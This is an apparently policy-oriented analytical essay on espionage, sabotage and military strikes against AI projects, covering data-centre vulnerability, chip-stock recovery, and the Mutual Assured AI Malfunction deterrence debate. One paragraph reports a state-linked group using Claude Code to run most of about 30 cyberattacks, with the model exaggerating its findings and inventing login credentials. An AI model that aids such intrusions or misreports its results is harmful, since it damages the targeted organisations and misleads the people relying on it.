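The best-documented cases involve insiders. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the systems that link them while secretly working with Chinese companies. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the alleged transfer of Samsung's memory technology to the Chinese chipmaker CXMT. Taiwanese prosecutors also charged three people in 2025 with taking secrets of TSMC's newest process, but they said the purpose was to help a Japanese equipment supplier.

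Outside hackers have also targeted chip companies and AI developers. The security company Proofpoint reported in July 2025 that three groups it linked to the Chinese state had sent phishing emails to Taiwanese chip companies. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023, but not into the systems that held its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

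Nobody has publicly shown that a state stole the weights of a leading American model. But *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that American intelligence agencies list AI as a priority target for foreign spies, and that the experts consulted for the paper consistently said states were targeting American AI. Gekker and several co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories. They disclose this interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations, but the public still has to take much of the threat on trust.

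In one case the hackers used AI to do the spying. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored, had misused its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people made only a handful of decisions in each attack. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Some outside researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical detail for anyone to confirm the account.

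The GTG-1002 case is relevant to the race because a Chinese group used an American model, Anthropic's Claude, for hacking. A state that is behind can use the leader's models this way until the developer notices. Anthropic did not report that the group had tried to steal Claude itself.

### Degrading a project unseen

A state that cannot catch up might try to make its rival's models worse. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it could use insiders to tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, or have hackers covertly sabotage a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs often produce unexpected results, so the victim might attribute a bad one to chance.

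This unpredictability is also a problem for the saboteur, who can't easily tell whether the operation worked. The damage may also be small. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if they find a fault ten days after it began, they can go back to an earlier copy and lose about ten days. If they never find it, they waste compute. The leader would fall back about four months if half its compute were wasted, by the same calculation as for a stolen method, and it could start to recover once the sabotage stopped. The leading laboratories also now use only a small share of their compute for pre-training, which has the longest training runs.

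No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a training run. The closest case involved an intern at ByteDance, which said in October 2024 that it had dismissed him for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project. The company denied rumours that it had lost tens of millions of dollars, but later sued him for about $1.1 million.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that states have not tried to sabotage AI projects, because good covert sabotage looks like an ordinary failure. The Stuxnet attacks on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant went on for about two years before the worm was discovered.

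### What Stuxnet achieved

The Stuxnet worm damaged the centrifuges that enrich uranium at Natanz, in Iran, while the control room's instruments showed nothing wrong. These centrifuges spin very fast and break easily. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a New York Times account reproduced by D'Ascanio (2015), reports that the Bush administration conceived the operation in 2006, when it saw few other good ways to slow Iran's programme, and that American and Israeli specialists built the worm together. The planners hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own engineers.

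*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) used international inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Even without sabotage, 10 percent of these machines could fail each year, so Iran lost more in a few months than it would in a normal year. Poor manufacturing might also explain the losses, but Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation.

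The Times's sources gave a similar number but a different date. They said just under 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running stopped working in the summer of 2010, soon after the worm was exposed. The two accounts may describe the same damage, in which case the inspectors' date is more reliable because they recorded the state of the plant at the time.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from two years to none. American officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, according to WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), while the Lowy Institute gives about one year. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily, as the Cato Institute reports. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of any impact circumstantial and thought the worm might even have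 helped Iran. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she explains that Iran began to protect its plants better, while the rest of the world wrongly believed the programme had suffered a major setback.

Output figures favour the lower estimates of the delay. Natanz produced low-enriched uranium faster than before between November 2009 and February 2010, when many of its centrifuges were probably breaking. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stock of this uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. These figures do not rule out a delay, since the plant was running far below its designed rate and might otherwise have produced more. David Sanger, who wrote the Times account, told WGBH that nobody will ever know whether Iran would have built much better centrifuges without the disruption. But the estimate of up to two years deserves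 the most suspicion, because it comes from the government that ordered the attacks.

The effect faded mainly because Iran could replace what broke. Its engineers had designed the plant for quick repairs, and in October 2011 the plant was producing about as much enriched uranium per unit of feed as in the summer of 2009, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011). Some of the harm may have lasted longer. Iran had limited supplies of certain metals for new centrifuges, and Albright told CBS News that the attack had hurt the Iranians' confidence.

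A covert cyberweapon also tends to lose its effectiveness once it is used. A programming error let Stuxnet spread around the world in 2010, and security researchers then publicly analyzed it. Even so, President Obama let the attacks continue while it was unclear how much Iran knew, and two newer versions hit Natanz in the following weeks, by the Times's account. But once a victim understands how an attacker got in, it can close that route and look for others. A state with a good way into a rival's AI laboratory therefore has a reason to save it for a time when a delay of a few months would matter most.

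### Openly disabling a project

An attacker that no longer cares about staying hidden can try to do more damage. Hendrycks and colleagues mention data centres' cooling systems and nearby power plants as targets. A supplier that serves many sites could be another. Such an operation gives the attacker more time but no information.

A cyberattack may not gain the attacker much time. If it only switches a system off, the outage lasts until engineers switch the system on again, unless the attack also breaks equipment that is hard to replace. When Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours. Large data centres also usually have backup generators. Even Colossus 2 has less than 8 percent of American compute, so an attacker would have to keep many sites down for months to slow the whole American effort. By then the United States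 would probably treat the campaign as an act of war.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

A RAND team led by Sella Nevo proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the kind of attacker that a laboratory's defences should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
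| 3 | Criminal groups and ordinary insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading states' cyber services |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

For level five, RAND assumes an attacker with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. It judged that no laboratory could yet stop such an attack, and that stopping one would probably require help from national security agencies. It recommends measures including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and encrypting them even while the model is running.

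Anthropic's published security standard is at about level three. In May 2025 the company introduced defences meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its strongest models' weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It did not claim that these would stop the most sophisticated state hackers. No leading laboratory has publicly shown that it meets level five.

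Expert rankings that Gekker and colleagues published in 2026 suggest that much of the work remains to be done. The experts ranked encrypting weights while a model runs and building a tamper-proof device to hold them among the ten most important tasks. A laboratory that already met level five would have little need to research either.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

A trailing state can gain more by stealing from the leader's AI projects than by spending the same money on chips. The $1 billion that RAND allows for the most ambitious operation would buy only 20,000 H100s at a smuggler's price of $50,000 each, which is less than 1 percent of the compute that Chinese developers can use. If spent on theft, the same money might obtain the result of a training programme that cost the leader far more. The leader has less to gain from stealing because it is already ahead.

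Deniability gives an attacker only limited protection. Gekker and colleagues write that the American government usually identifies who carried out a major cyber operation, but finds it harder to prove this in public. A trailing state therefore can't count on staying hidden from Washington, though it can make open retaliation difficult to justify. It may also doubt that Washington would retaliate at all, because the United States has never said what it would do if a foreign state stole a model's weights or sabotaged a data centre, and most of the targets belong to private companies. The experts ranked a policy to deter such attacks as the most important priority.

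Sabotage is harder than theft, which favours the stronger side. Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyberweapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, because they are so complex to build. The Americans could test Stuxnet on centrifuges that Libya had given up. A trailing state would need a large cluster like the target's to rehearse an attack on a frontier training run, and it lacks one.

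AI will probably help the leader more in defending a few well-guarded training clusters, while the trailing state keeps the advantage against the leader's many suppliers, contractors and employees. The leader can use its best models to find flaws in its own systems before rivals have comparable models, and with more chips it can run more copies to watch its networks. Anthropic tried to use such a head start when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. But the head start lasts only months, and a fix doesn't protect defenders until they install it. AI also writes a growing share of software, and Gekker and colleagues warn that it may add flaws faster than people can review the code.

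A rich laboratory might eventually become too hard to hack. After a few serious incidents, it could disconnect its training clusters from the internet, screen its staff more strictly and have AI agents check every change to its code. A trailing state that still wanted to stop the project might then have only physical force left.

Complete protection is unlikely, however. Attackers got into Natanz even though it had no connection to the internet. A laboratory that serves customers also has to keep copies of its model weights in many data centres, possibly including foreign ones such as OpenAI's planned site in the Emirates. A secret government project could avoid that risk by never releasing its models, but rivals would probably fear such a project most.

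Good cyber defences could lead a very frightened state to attack more violently. In the earlier example of a state that saw an 80 percent chance of losing 100, the net gain was 22 from a covert act and 8 from a missile strike. If better security meant that the covert act removed only 5 percent of the danger instead of 30, it would prevent an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4. Its net gain would fall to 2, and the strike would become the better choice. A calmer state that put the chance at 20 percent would then lose from either kind of attack, so better security would stop it from attacking at all.

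## Physical attacks on data centres and the delay they cause

Drones and missiles can destroy chips that a cyberattack could only switch off. The first known military strikes on a large American technology company's data centres came in the Gulf in March 2026, and some of the sites were still out of use that autumn. A much larger attack on American AI would probably set it back by between a few months and three years, depending mostly on whether new chips kept arriving.

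### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, posted a notice that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the site and its generators, according to 404 Media. The next day Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

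The fires made the damage worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's notice listed structural damage, lost power and water damage from putting out the fires. From the start, the company expected a long recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

News reports disagree about how many sites Iran damaged. Some count buildings, while others count availability zones, Amazon's term for groups of one or more data centres that back each other up. Amazon's notices report damage to three facilities on 1 and 2 March. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, and in April Amazon lost the use of a second zone there. Amazon's March notice had reported direct hits on only two facilities in the Emirates, but by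 September the company described all three of its zones there as affected, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

A customer can normally keep running after losing one zone by switching to another in the same region. The strikes took out two of the three Emirati zones at once, so the usual backup plans failed, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. Banking apps, payment platforms and corporate services went down.

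In mid-September Amazon announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company had tried every way of recovering customers' data in Bahrain. More than 130 computing services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five in each place, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. At the end of October the company was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

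Customers lost less than these figures suggest, because Amazon advised them to move to other regions after the first Bahrain zone failed in March, and most had moved before the second failed in April.

### What Iran was trying to do

Iran's Revolutionary Guard accused American technology companies of contributing to the attacks on Iran, and named Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia. In late March it published a list of 18 possible targets, including the Emirati company G42. Iran also claimed to have attacked Microsoft sites, but this remains unconfirmed. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that aided military action against Iran, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

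Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) noted that it was unclear in early March whether Iran had meant to hit Amazon. The later threats and the loss of two of Amazon's zones at nearly the same time make an accident less likely.

Nothing suggests that Iran wanted to slow a frontier AI project. Amazon's sites were ordinary cloud data centres, and hitting them made the war more damaging for Washington and its Gulf hosts. The strikes on them were a tiny part of the campaign, in which Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the Emirates. Iran was already at war, so the strikes are weak evidence on whether a country such as China would attack an American training cluster.

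The drone strikes are better evidence of how long repairs take. Six months later, Amazon, one of the world's richest companies, had not repaired the damage done by a few drones. But it could serve its customers from other countries in the meantime and had little reason to rush expensive equipment into a place Iran might hit again, so a government that badly needed a particular cluster might rebuild it faster.

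A strike on an AI developer's data centre would destroy chips and interrupt work, a different loss from that of Amazon's customers. The developer can keep copies of its models and code in many places, so it would still have its models and know how it had built them.

### The Emirates' five-gigawatt campus

The war has changed how the Emirates plans to build its AI campus, but it has not stopped construction. The original plan put all five gigawatts on one 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, as a potential target and showed its supposed location on a map. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites anonymous sources that by September officials were likely to spread the later phases across the country. G42, which leads the project, maintained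 that work was going as planned.

Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion, and its builders expect to keep the original site and add some protection. The first 200 megawatts should start running in the last quarter of 2026. It is less certain who will use the rest. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant but had not signed a lease by September, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress.

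The United States eased the Emirates' access to chips during the war. A rule published in July lets G42 and its cloud company, Core42, buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Work on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects has generally continued, although insurance costs have risen sharply and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has delayed some sites.

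New commitments will show the effect of the strikes better than projects already under way, because a company that has started building loses a lot by leaving. The evidence is mixed. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. But Tahir Gok, a consultant on digital infrastructure, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about the region. Amazon, Google, Nvidia and others would not discuss their plans.

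### How fast a stock of chips recovers

An attacker who destroys a rival's chips gains surprisingly little time if the rival's supply of new chips is growing fast. Suppose the leader has a stock of 100, growing 2.5-fold a year, and an attack destroys 90 of it. If new chips keep arriving as planned, the stock after t years is:

stock = 100 × 2.5^t − 90

The leader's stock returns to 100 after about 8 months, when 2.5^t reaches 1.9. After one year it is 160 instead of 250. Without the attack it would have passed 160 about six months earlier, so the leader is about six months behind its original path. After two years the stock is 535 instead of 625, and the lag has shrunk to two months.

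The leader can recover this way without replacing any destroyed chips, because each year's planned additions are so large that the old stock soon matters little. Stockpiles lose value quickly for the same reason.

The lag in chip stock leaves out the work that the lost chips would have done. In the first year, the leader could do only about 45 percent of its planned computing. If we count all the computing it has ever done, the lag after two years is about four months rather than two.

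Slower growth makes an attack much more effective. If the stock would have grown only 1.5-fold a year, the leader would need 19 months to get back to 100, and after two years it would still be 15 months behind.

A loss of investment would have a similar effect. Suppose the attack frightens investors and insurers so much that only half of the planned chips arrive, while planned growth stays at 2.5-fold. The leader then takes more than 13 months to return to its old level, and after two years it is 11 months behind. The Gulf strikes made investors more cautious, but no one has reported that they halved construction. They were also small, and companies worried about the Gulf can build in Texas. If Texas also seemed unsafe, companies might find nowhere better, so their government would probably have to share the risk.

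### Strikes on chip factories

Destroying the factories that make AI chips would do more lasting harm than destroying the chips already in use. At most about ten plants handle the world's most advanced fabrication and packaging of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan produces most of the output. A damaged plant would need new machines from ASML and a few other suppliers, so rebuilding could take years.

The table applies the earlier calculation to three attacks. The first destroys 90 percent of the leader's chips. The second leaves existing chips intact but stops 90 percent of new supply for at least three years. The third does both. Each figure is how many months the leader's chip stock lags behind its original path.

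| Time since the attack | Chips destroyed | New supply stopped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 months | 11 | 5 | 30 |
| 1 year | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 years | 2 | 18 | 30 |
| 3 years | 1 | 24 | 30 |

An attack on factories is therefore most useful to a state that fears what its rival will be able to do in two or three years. If the rival is only weeks away from a dangerous model, it already has most of the chips it needs, and losing future supply will hardly slow it down. An attack on data centres is more useful against a near-term threat, because nearly all of its effect comes in the first year.

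China would also hurt itself by attacking Taiwan's factories, since it depends on them too. The United States does not depend on SMIC's plants for AI chips, so it would lose far less by destroying them. But it can already restrict SMIC's output without starting a war, by controlling tools and memory.

### A simulation of larger attacks

In a 2026 simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute, attacks also delayed a rival but didn't stop it. The simulation sets a target amount of effective compute, such as the amount superintelligence is supposed to require, and calculates when each country would reach it. It then removes compute from a country and calculates how much later that country would get there.

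The simulation combines a published forecast of the world's compute with Epoch AI's data on where the chips are. It starts from ChinaTalk's estimate that China has 14 percent of the world's compute and cuts this to 9 percent by the time of the attack, assuming that the United States will have closed off some of China's smuggling, renting and legal purchases of chips. It takes algorithmic progress from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which more compute produces better algorithms and AI systems increasingly do the research.

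| Size of attack | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain | Data centres: little delay, even if 90 percent of compute is lost. Supply chain: a maximum delay nearly ten times as long, but a much shorter one if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Both | About the same maximum delay, but late attacks remain useful |
| Maximal | Both, then 90 percent of the new compute installed each month | Much longer delays |

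In these cases, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Across all dates, the simulation suggests that extensive attacks would cause a delay of roughly one to five years.

Causing even the smaller delays would take a very large operation. The simulation implies several dozen data centres and factories as targets, some of which would take more than one strike. A rough calculation supports this. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 14.4 million were American. If every American site were as large as Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100e, about 12 sites would hold 90 percent of the American total. Most sites are much smaller, so the real number of sites would be several times higher. China's chips are also spread out.

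The attack would be harder for China than for the United States. China would have to destroy more compute, much of it across the Pacific, with armed forces less able than America's to fight so far from home. If the United States attacked Chinese data centres in return, China might end up further behind than before.

### Giving the surviving chips to one laboratory

The attacked state can also shorten the delay by redirecting its surviving compute to AI research. In the simulation, the government takes nine tenths of the surviving compute, and of all later additions, and gives it to the leading laboratory, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This almost cancels the delay from a medium attack.

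At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100e were probably running worldwide, of which 72 percent, or 11.5 million, were American. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of the American total and one laboratory received 90 percent of the rest, it would have about 1.04 million. OpenAI used an estimated 1.74 million, but about half of that served users, which left around 870,000 for research and training. The chosen laboratory would therefore have slightly more compute for research and training than OpenAI had before the attack.

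A weaker attack could speed up the leading laboratory. If half of the American chips survived and that laboratory received nine tenths of them, it would have 5.2 million H100e, about six times what OpenAI had for research. In the simulation, attacks on the supply chain alone carry the same danger. If China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, it might instead frighten Washington into giving one laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had.

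These figures probably make pooling look easier than it would be. If an attacker hit the largest sites first, the remaining clusters would be smaller, scattered across the country and made up of different kinds of chips. They could run experiments and copies of a model, but they would be much less useful for one large training run. The government would also have to take chips from cloud customers during a war, when hospitals, banks and the armed forces might need them. And if it had already pooled its compute before the attack, it could not make up for the losses this way.

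### Assumptions that could change the result

The simulation's short delays depend heavily on fast algorithmic progress. Suppose repeated attacks keep the defender's compute 90 percent below its planned level. The delay in reaching a given amount of effective compute is then:

delay in years = ln(10) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

If chips alone improve, at 2.5-fold a year, the delay is 30 months. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the delay falls to 14 months. If automated research raises the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency to ninefold, it falls to 9 months.

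This calculation assumes that the attacks do not slow algorithmic progress, which is unlikely because research also needs chips. The simulation does link algorithmic progress to compute, but outsiders have little evidence on how strong the link is. The delays could be considerably longer than three years if losing 90 percent of its chips left a laboratory unable to run most of its important experiments, or shorter if researchers could find good ideas with small experiments.

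*Against racing to AGI* extends the argument that attacks would cause only short delays. It predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in training across many sites will eventually make it possible to go beyond today's frontier without big data centres. An attacker would then have no targets left that were worth a war. The argument is strongest for a fixed level of ability, because a state that still had big data centres could use the same methods to build something better. But a state that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether is worried about a fixed level, so the argument matters a great deal to it.

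The simulation also assumes that the defender keeps building on its original schedule, whatever that costs. If investors gave up and the government did not replace them, the delay would grow, as in the example where half of the planned chips arrived. Construction in the Gulf since March offers only limited support for this assumption, because most of it has been on projects that companies had already agreed to. A government might still pay to rebuild, taking the attack as evidence that the data centres were valuable. The American government has funded costly military projects before, and a frightened Congress would probably fund this one.

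A larger problem is that the simulation counts only chips. An attack on dozens of sites on American soil would start a major war between nuclear powers. Factories, power stations, ports and skilled workers would then be at risk too, and AI research might stop however many chips were left. This mainly limits how the simulation can be used, because it estimates only the delay caused by losing chips, and in a war that large the loss of chips might not be the main problem.

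The attacker also has to choose a date without knowing how close its rival is to building dangerous AI. Early attacks cause the longest delays because they prevent years of chip production, but at that stage there is little proof that the rival's AI will ever be dangerous. By the time there is strong proof, most of the chips are in place. This timing problem also affects whether anyone would believe a threat to attack.

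The delay caused by an attack might not help the attacker much. A state that had lost its data centres would probably put its AI work under military control, hide it better and prioritise abilities that could prevent another attack. The attacker would still be behind in chips, and would now be at war. If it had hoped to give researchers time to make AI safer, the attack might also make the victim less willing to share research or accept inspections.

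### Hardening, burial and dispersal

A state can make its data centres harder to destroy, but nobody has published good figures for the cost. The cheaper measures include nets that catch drones and equipment that jams them. Interceptors, blast-resistant walls and underground buildings cost much more. The Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain have promised to harden their sites but have given no details, and Reuters could not find out how G42's changes would affect the cost or schedule of the Emirati campus.

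Hindustan Times gives an estimate of at least $50 billion for each gigawatt of AI capacity, mostly because of the chips. (Stargate UAE's $30 billion for one gigawatt is well below this, perhaps because the two figures cover different things.) As a rough calculation, if protection adds 5 percent, or $2.5 billion, to the cost of a $50 billion site, it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the site by more than five percentage points over the site's life. A company in the Gulf might well expect a reduction that large, but a company in Ohio has much less reason to, even if its site matters more to national security. Washington would therefore probably have to pay for hardening or require it.

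The delay caused by fortifying a data centre may cost as much as the concrete. A one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, according to a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If that cost grows in proportion to size, a gigawatt site that took an extra year because it was built underground would lose more than $5 billion, or 10 percent of the $50 billion, before paying for the digging. The Gulf is especially exposed to delays because quick and easy construction was one of the main things it offered American companies.

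**Burial** is more practical for small data centres than for large ones. American, Chinese and European companies already run data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves. Emirati officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, which would protect a small, valuable system at an affordable cost. A gigawatt cluster is much harder to bury because it needs a lot of space and a way to remove heat, and it would still depend on power from outside.

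**Dispersal** reduces how much one attack can destroy. If the Emirates split five gigawatts equally among ten sites, a successful strike on one would destroy 10 percent of the capacity instead of all of it. But the Emirates would then have to guard ten sites, and short-range air defences at one site do little to protect the others. Limited dispersal can also fail. Amazon had three zones in the Emirates so that it could survive the loss of one, but it lost two at once.

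Spreading chips across sites also makes them less useful for training. The sites need many more fast links between them, and the operator may struggle to use them as a single supercomputer, as the French technology site KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA* points out. Serving customers is easier to split across sites, since each can run its own copies of a model. So far, developers have moved towards ever larger single sites, which puts more of a country's compute in one place.

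Secrecy offers limited protection to large AI campuses because they are visible in satellite images. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that such sites are on Google Maps and hard to protect against drones. Oracle is adding data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia and will not disclose all their locations, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), which may help protect ordinary cloud sites.

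Spare capacity in another country may be the most practical protection for many users. Oracle's Gulf customers have begun to ask for "digital embassies", which would let them move a national cloud service abroad in an emergency while keeping it under their own country's control. The Emirates has already relaxed its rules so that some organisations can keep data abroad while Amazon repairs its sites. A bank or a ministry can move abroad fairly easily because it needs little compute. An AI laboratory that lost a million chips would have to find a million more, and in a war over AI its allies might be unwilling to share their own.

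## Whether threats of sabotage deter

An attack on a rival's AI would usually only delay it, and would risk a war. But the threat of an attack might deter the rival from going too far. That is the hope behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025. Such a threat could well make a government hesitate before an obvious bid for dominance, but it is much less likely to restrain gradual progress towards the same capabilities.

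### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals have reason to fear for their survival either way.
2. Rivals cannot rely on promises. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use, according to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics.
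3. Rivals can discover a dangerous project and disable it, and its owner cannot protect it at a bearable cost.
4. Every state therefore expects to lose its project if it goes too far, and holds back.

For the third step, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and only one frightened rival would need to attempt sabotage.

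They expect rivals to respond in stages, which they arrange as an escalation ladder:

- espionage against a developer's staff and facilities;
- covert sabotage of training runs, or theft of the model;
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants;
- physical attacks on the same targets;
- wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

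Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default regime, meaning that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers, without any treaty. They also want states to maintain it by explaining what would provoke each response, building large data centres far from cities, keeping chips away from reckless regimes and agreeing not to fortify their sites. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter who defended MAIM under their article treated the current vulnerability of AI projects as a fact and keeping them vulnerable as advice to states.

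The claim that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage is well supported, since no leading laboratory has publicly shown that it can stop the best state hackers. But a vulnerable project may not be deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies plan to hand AI research over to AI, the activity the two authors most want states to deter. Companies that feared sabotage enough to hold back would be unlikely to announce such plans.

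### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

The model for MAIM is mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in reply. Wildeford and Delaney, of the think tank IAPS, list seven features that make this work and argue that AI lacks, or may lack, all of them. The main differences concern four points:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
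| What a rival can see | Missile launches, within minutes | Large data centres, but not how capable the models inside are |
| What triggers a response | A launch | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
| What harm follows | Destroyed cities, quickly and almost certainly | A delay of months or years, if the sabotage works |
| Whether both sides stay vulnerable | Yes, as long as enough weapons survive a first strike | For now, but states could bury, scatter or hide their chips |

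Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate, while under MAIM they threaten to act first, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive an attack. It also doesn't need to reveal itself, because the owner risks losing the project whoever does the damage.

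This answers two of the seven objections, but the four differences in the table remain. If the sabotage is anonymous, the owner also can't tell which activity to give up or whom to negotiate with. The Iranian comparison gives little reason to expect sabotage to deter either. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and its stock of enriched uranium still grew about tenfold in the five years around the Stuxnet attacks.

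States also have to act to preserve mutual vulnerability. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences so that each could still destroy the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar agreement to limit the fortification of data centres. But companies in the Gulf are already hardening their data centres against Iranian drones, and any limit would have to allow that while forbidding protection against a great power.

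### Whether rivals can see the danger in time

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives four reasons why states will misjudge each other's progress. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but new algorithms and model designs may matter as much. Progress may come in sudden jumps. Intelligence services would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, often with several sites each. And spying to check on a rival looks much like spying to steal its work, so it may itself raise tensions.

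He cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials. R1 is good evidence that outsiders can miss an advance in methods, though it did not put China ahead.

A state might therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and Washington takes this for a dash to superintelligence. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 1 in 100 projects that an intelligence agency examines is dangerous, and the agency recognises 90 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are real is:

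(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15 percent

These rates are invented, but real dangers are so rare that most of even a good agency's alarms would be false. The agency should first respond to an alarm with a step that is easy to take and to reverse, such as asking a question or requesting an inspection.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would improve it. That is fair, but MAIM gives each state a continuing reason to act on what it believes its rivals are doing, even when it may be mistaken. MAIM also requires rivals to be able to spy on each other, while Hendrycks and Khoja want laboratories to guard their models better against terrorists. These aims are compatible only if security improves enough to stop terrorists but not enough to stop the Chinese or American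 state.

At present, China probably knows more about American AI development than the United States knows about China's. Arnold notes that American laboratories are poorly protected and that China's closed political system makes its laboratories harder to infiltrate. This helps MAIM, which depends most on the trailing state's ability to watch the leader.

### Where the red line would be

AI improves in small steps, which are harder for a government to recognise than a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, because no single step towards superintelligence seems worth a war.

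Hendrycks and Khoja propose one line, an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI entirely on its own. They distinguish this from today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers. Yet a laboratory could move from one to the other gradually, by handing over a few more tasks each month, and an outsider would struggle to tell when the AI systems had begun working entirely on their own.

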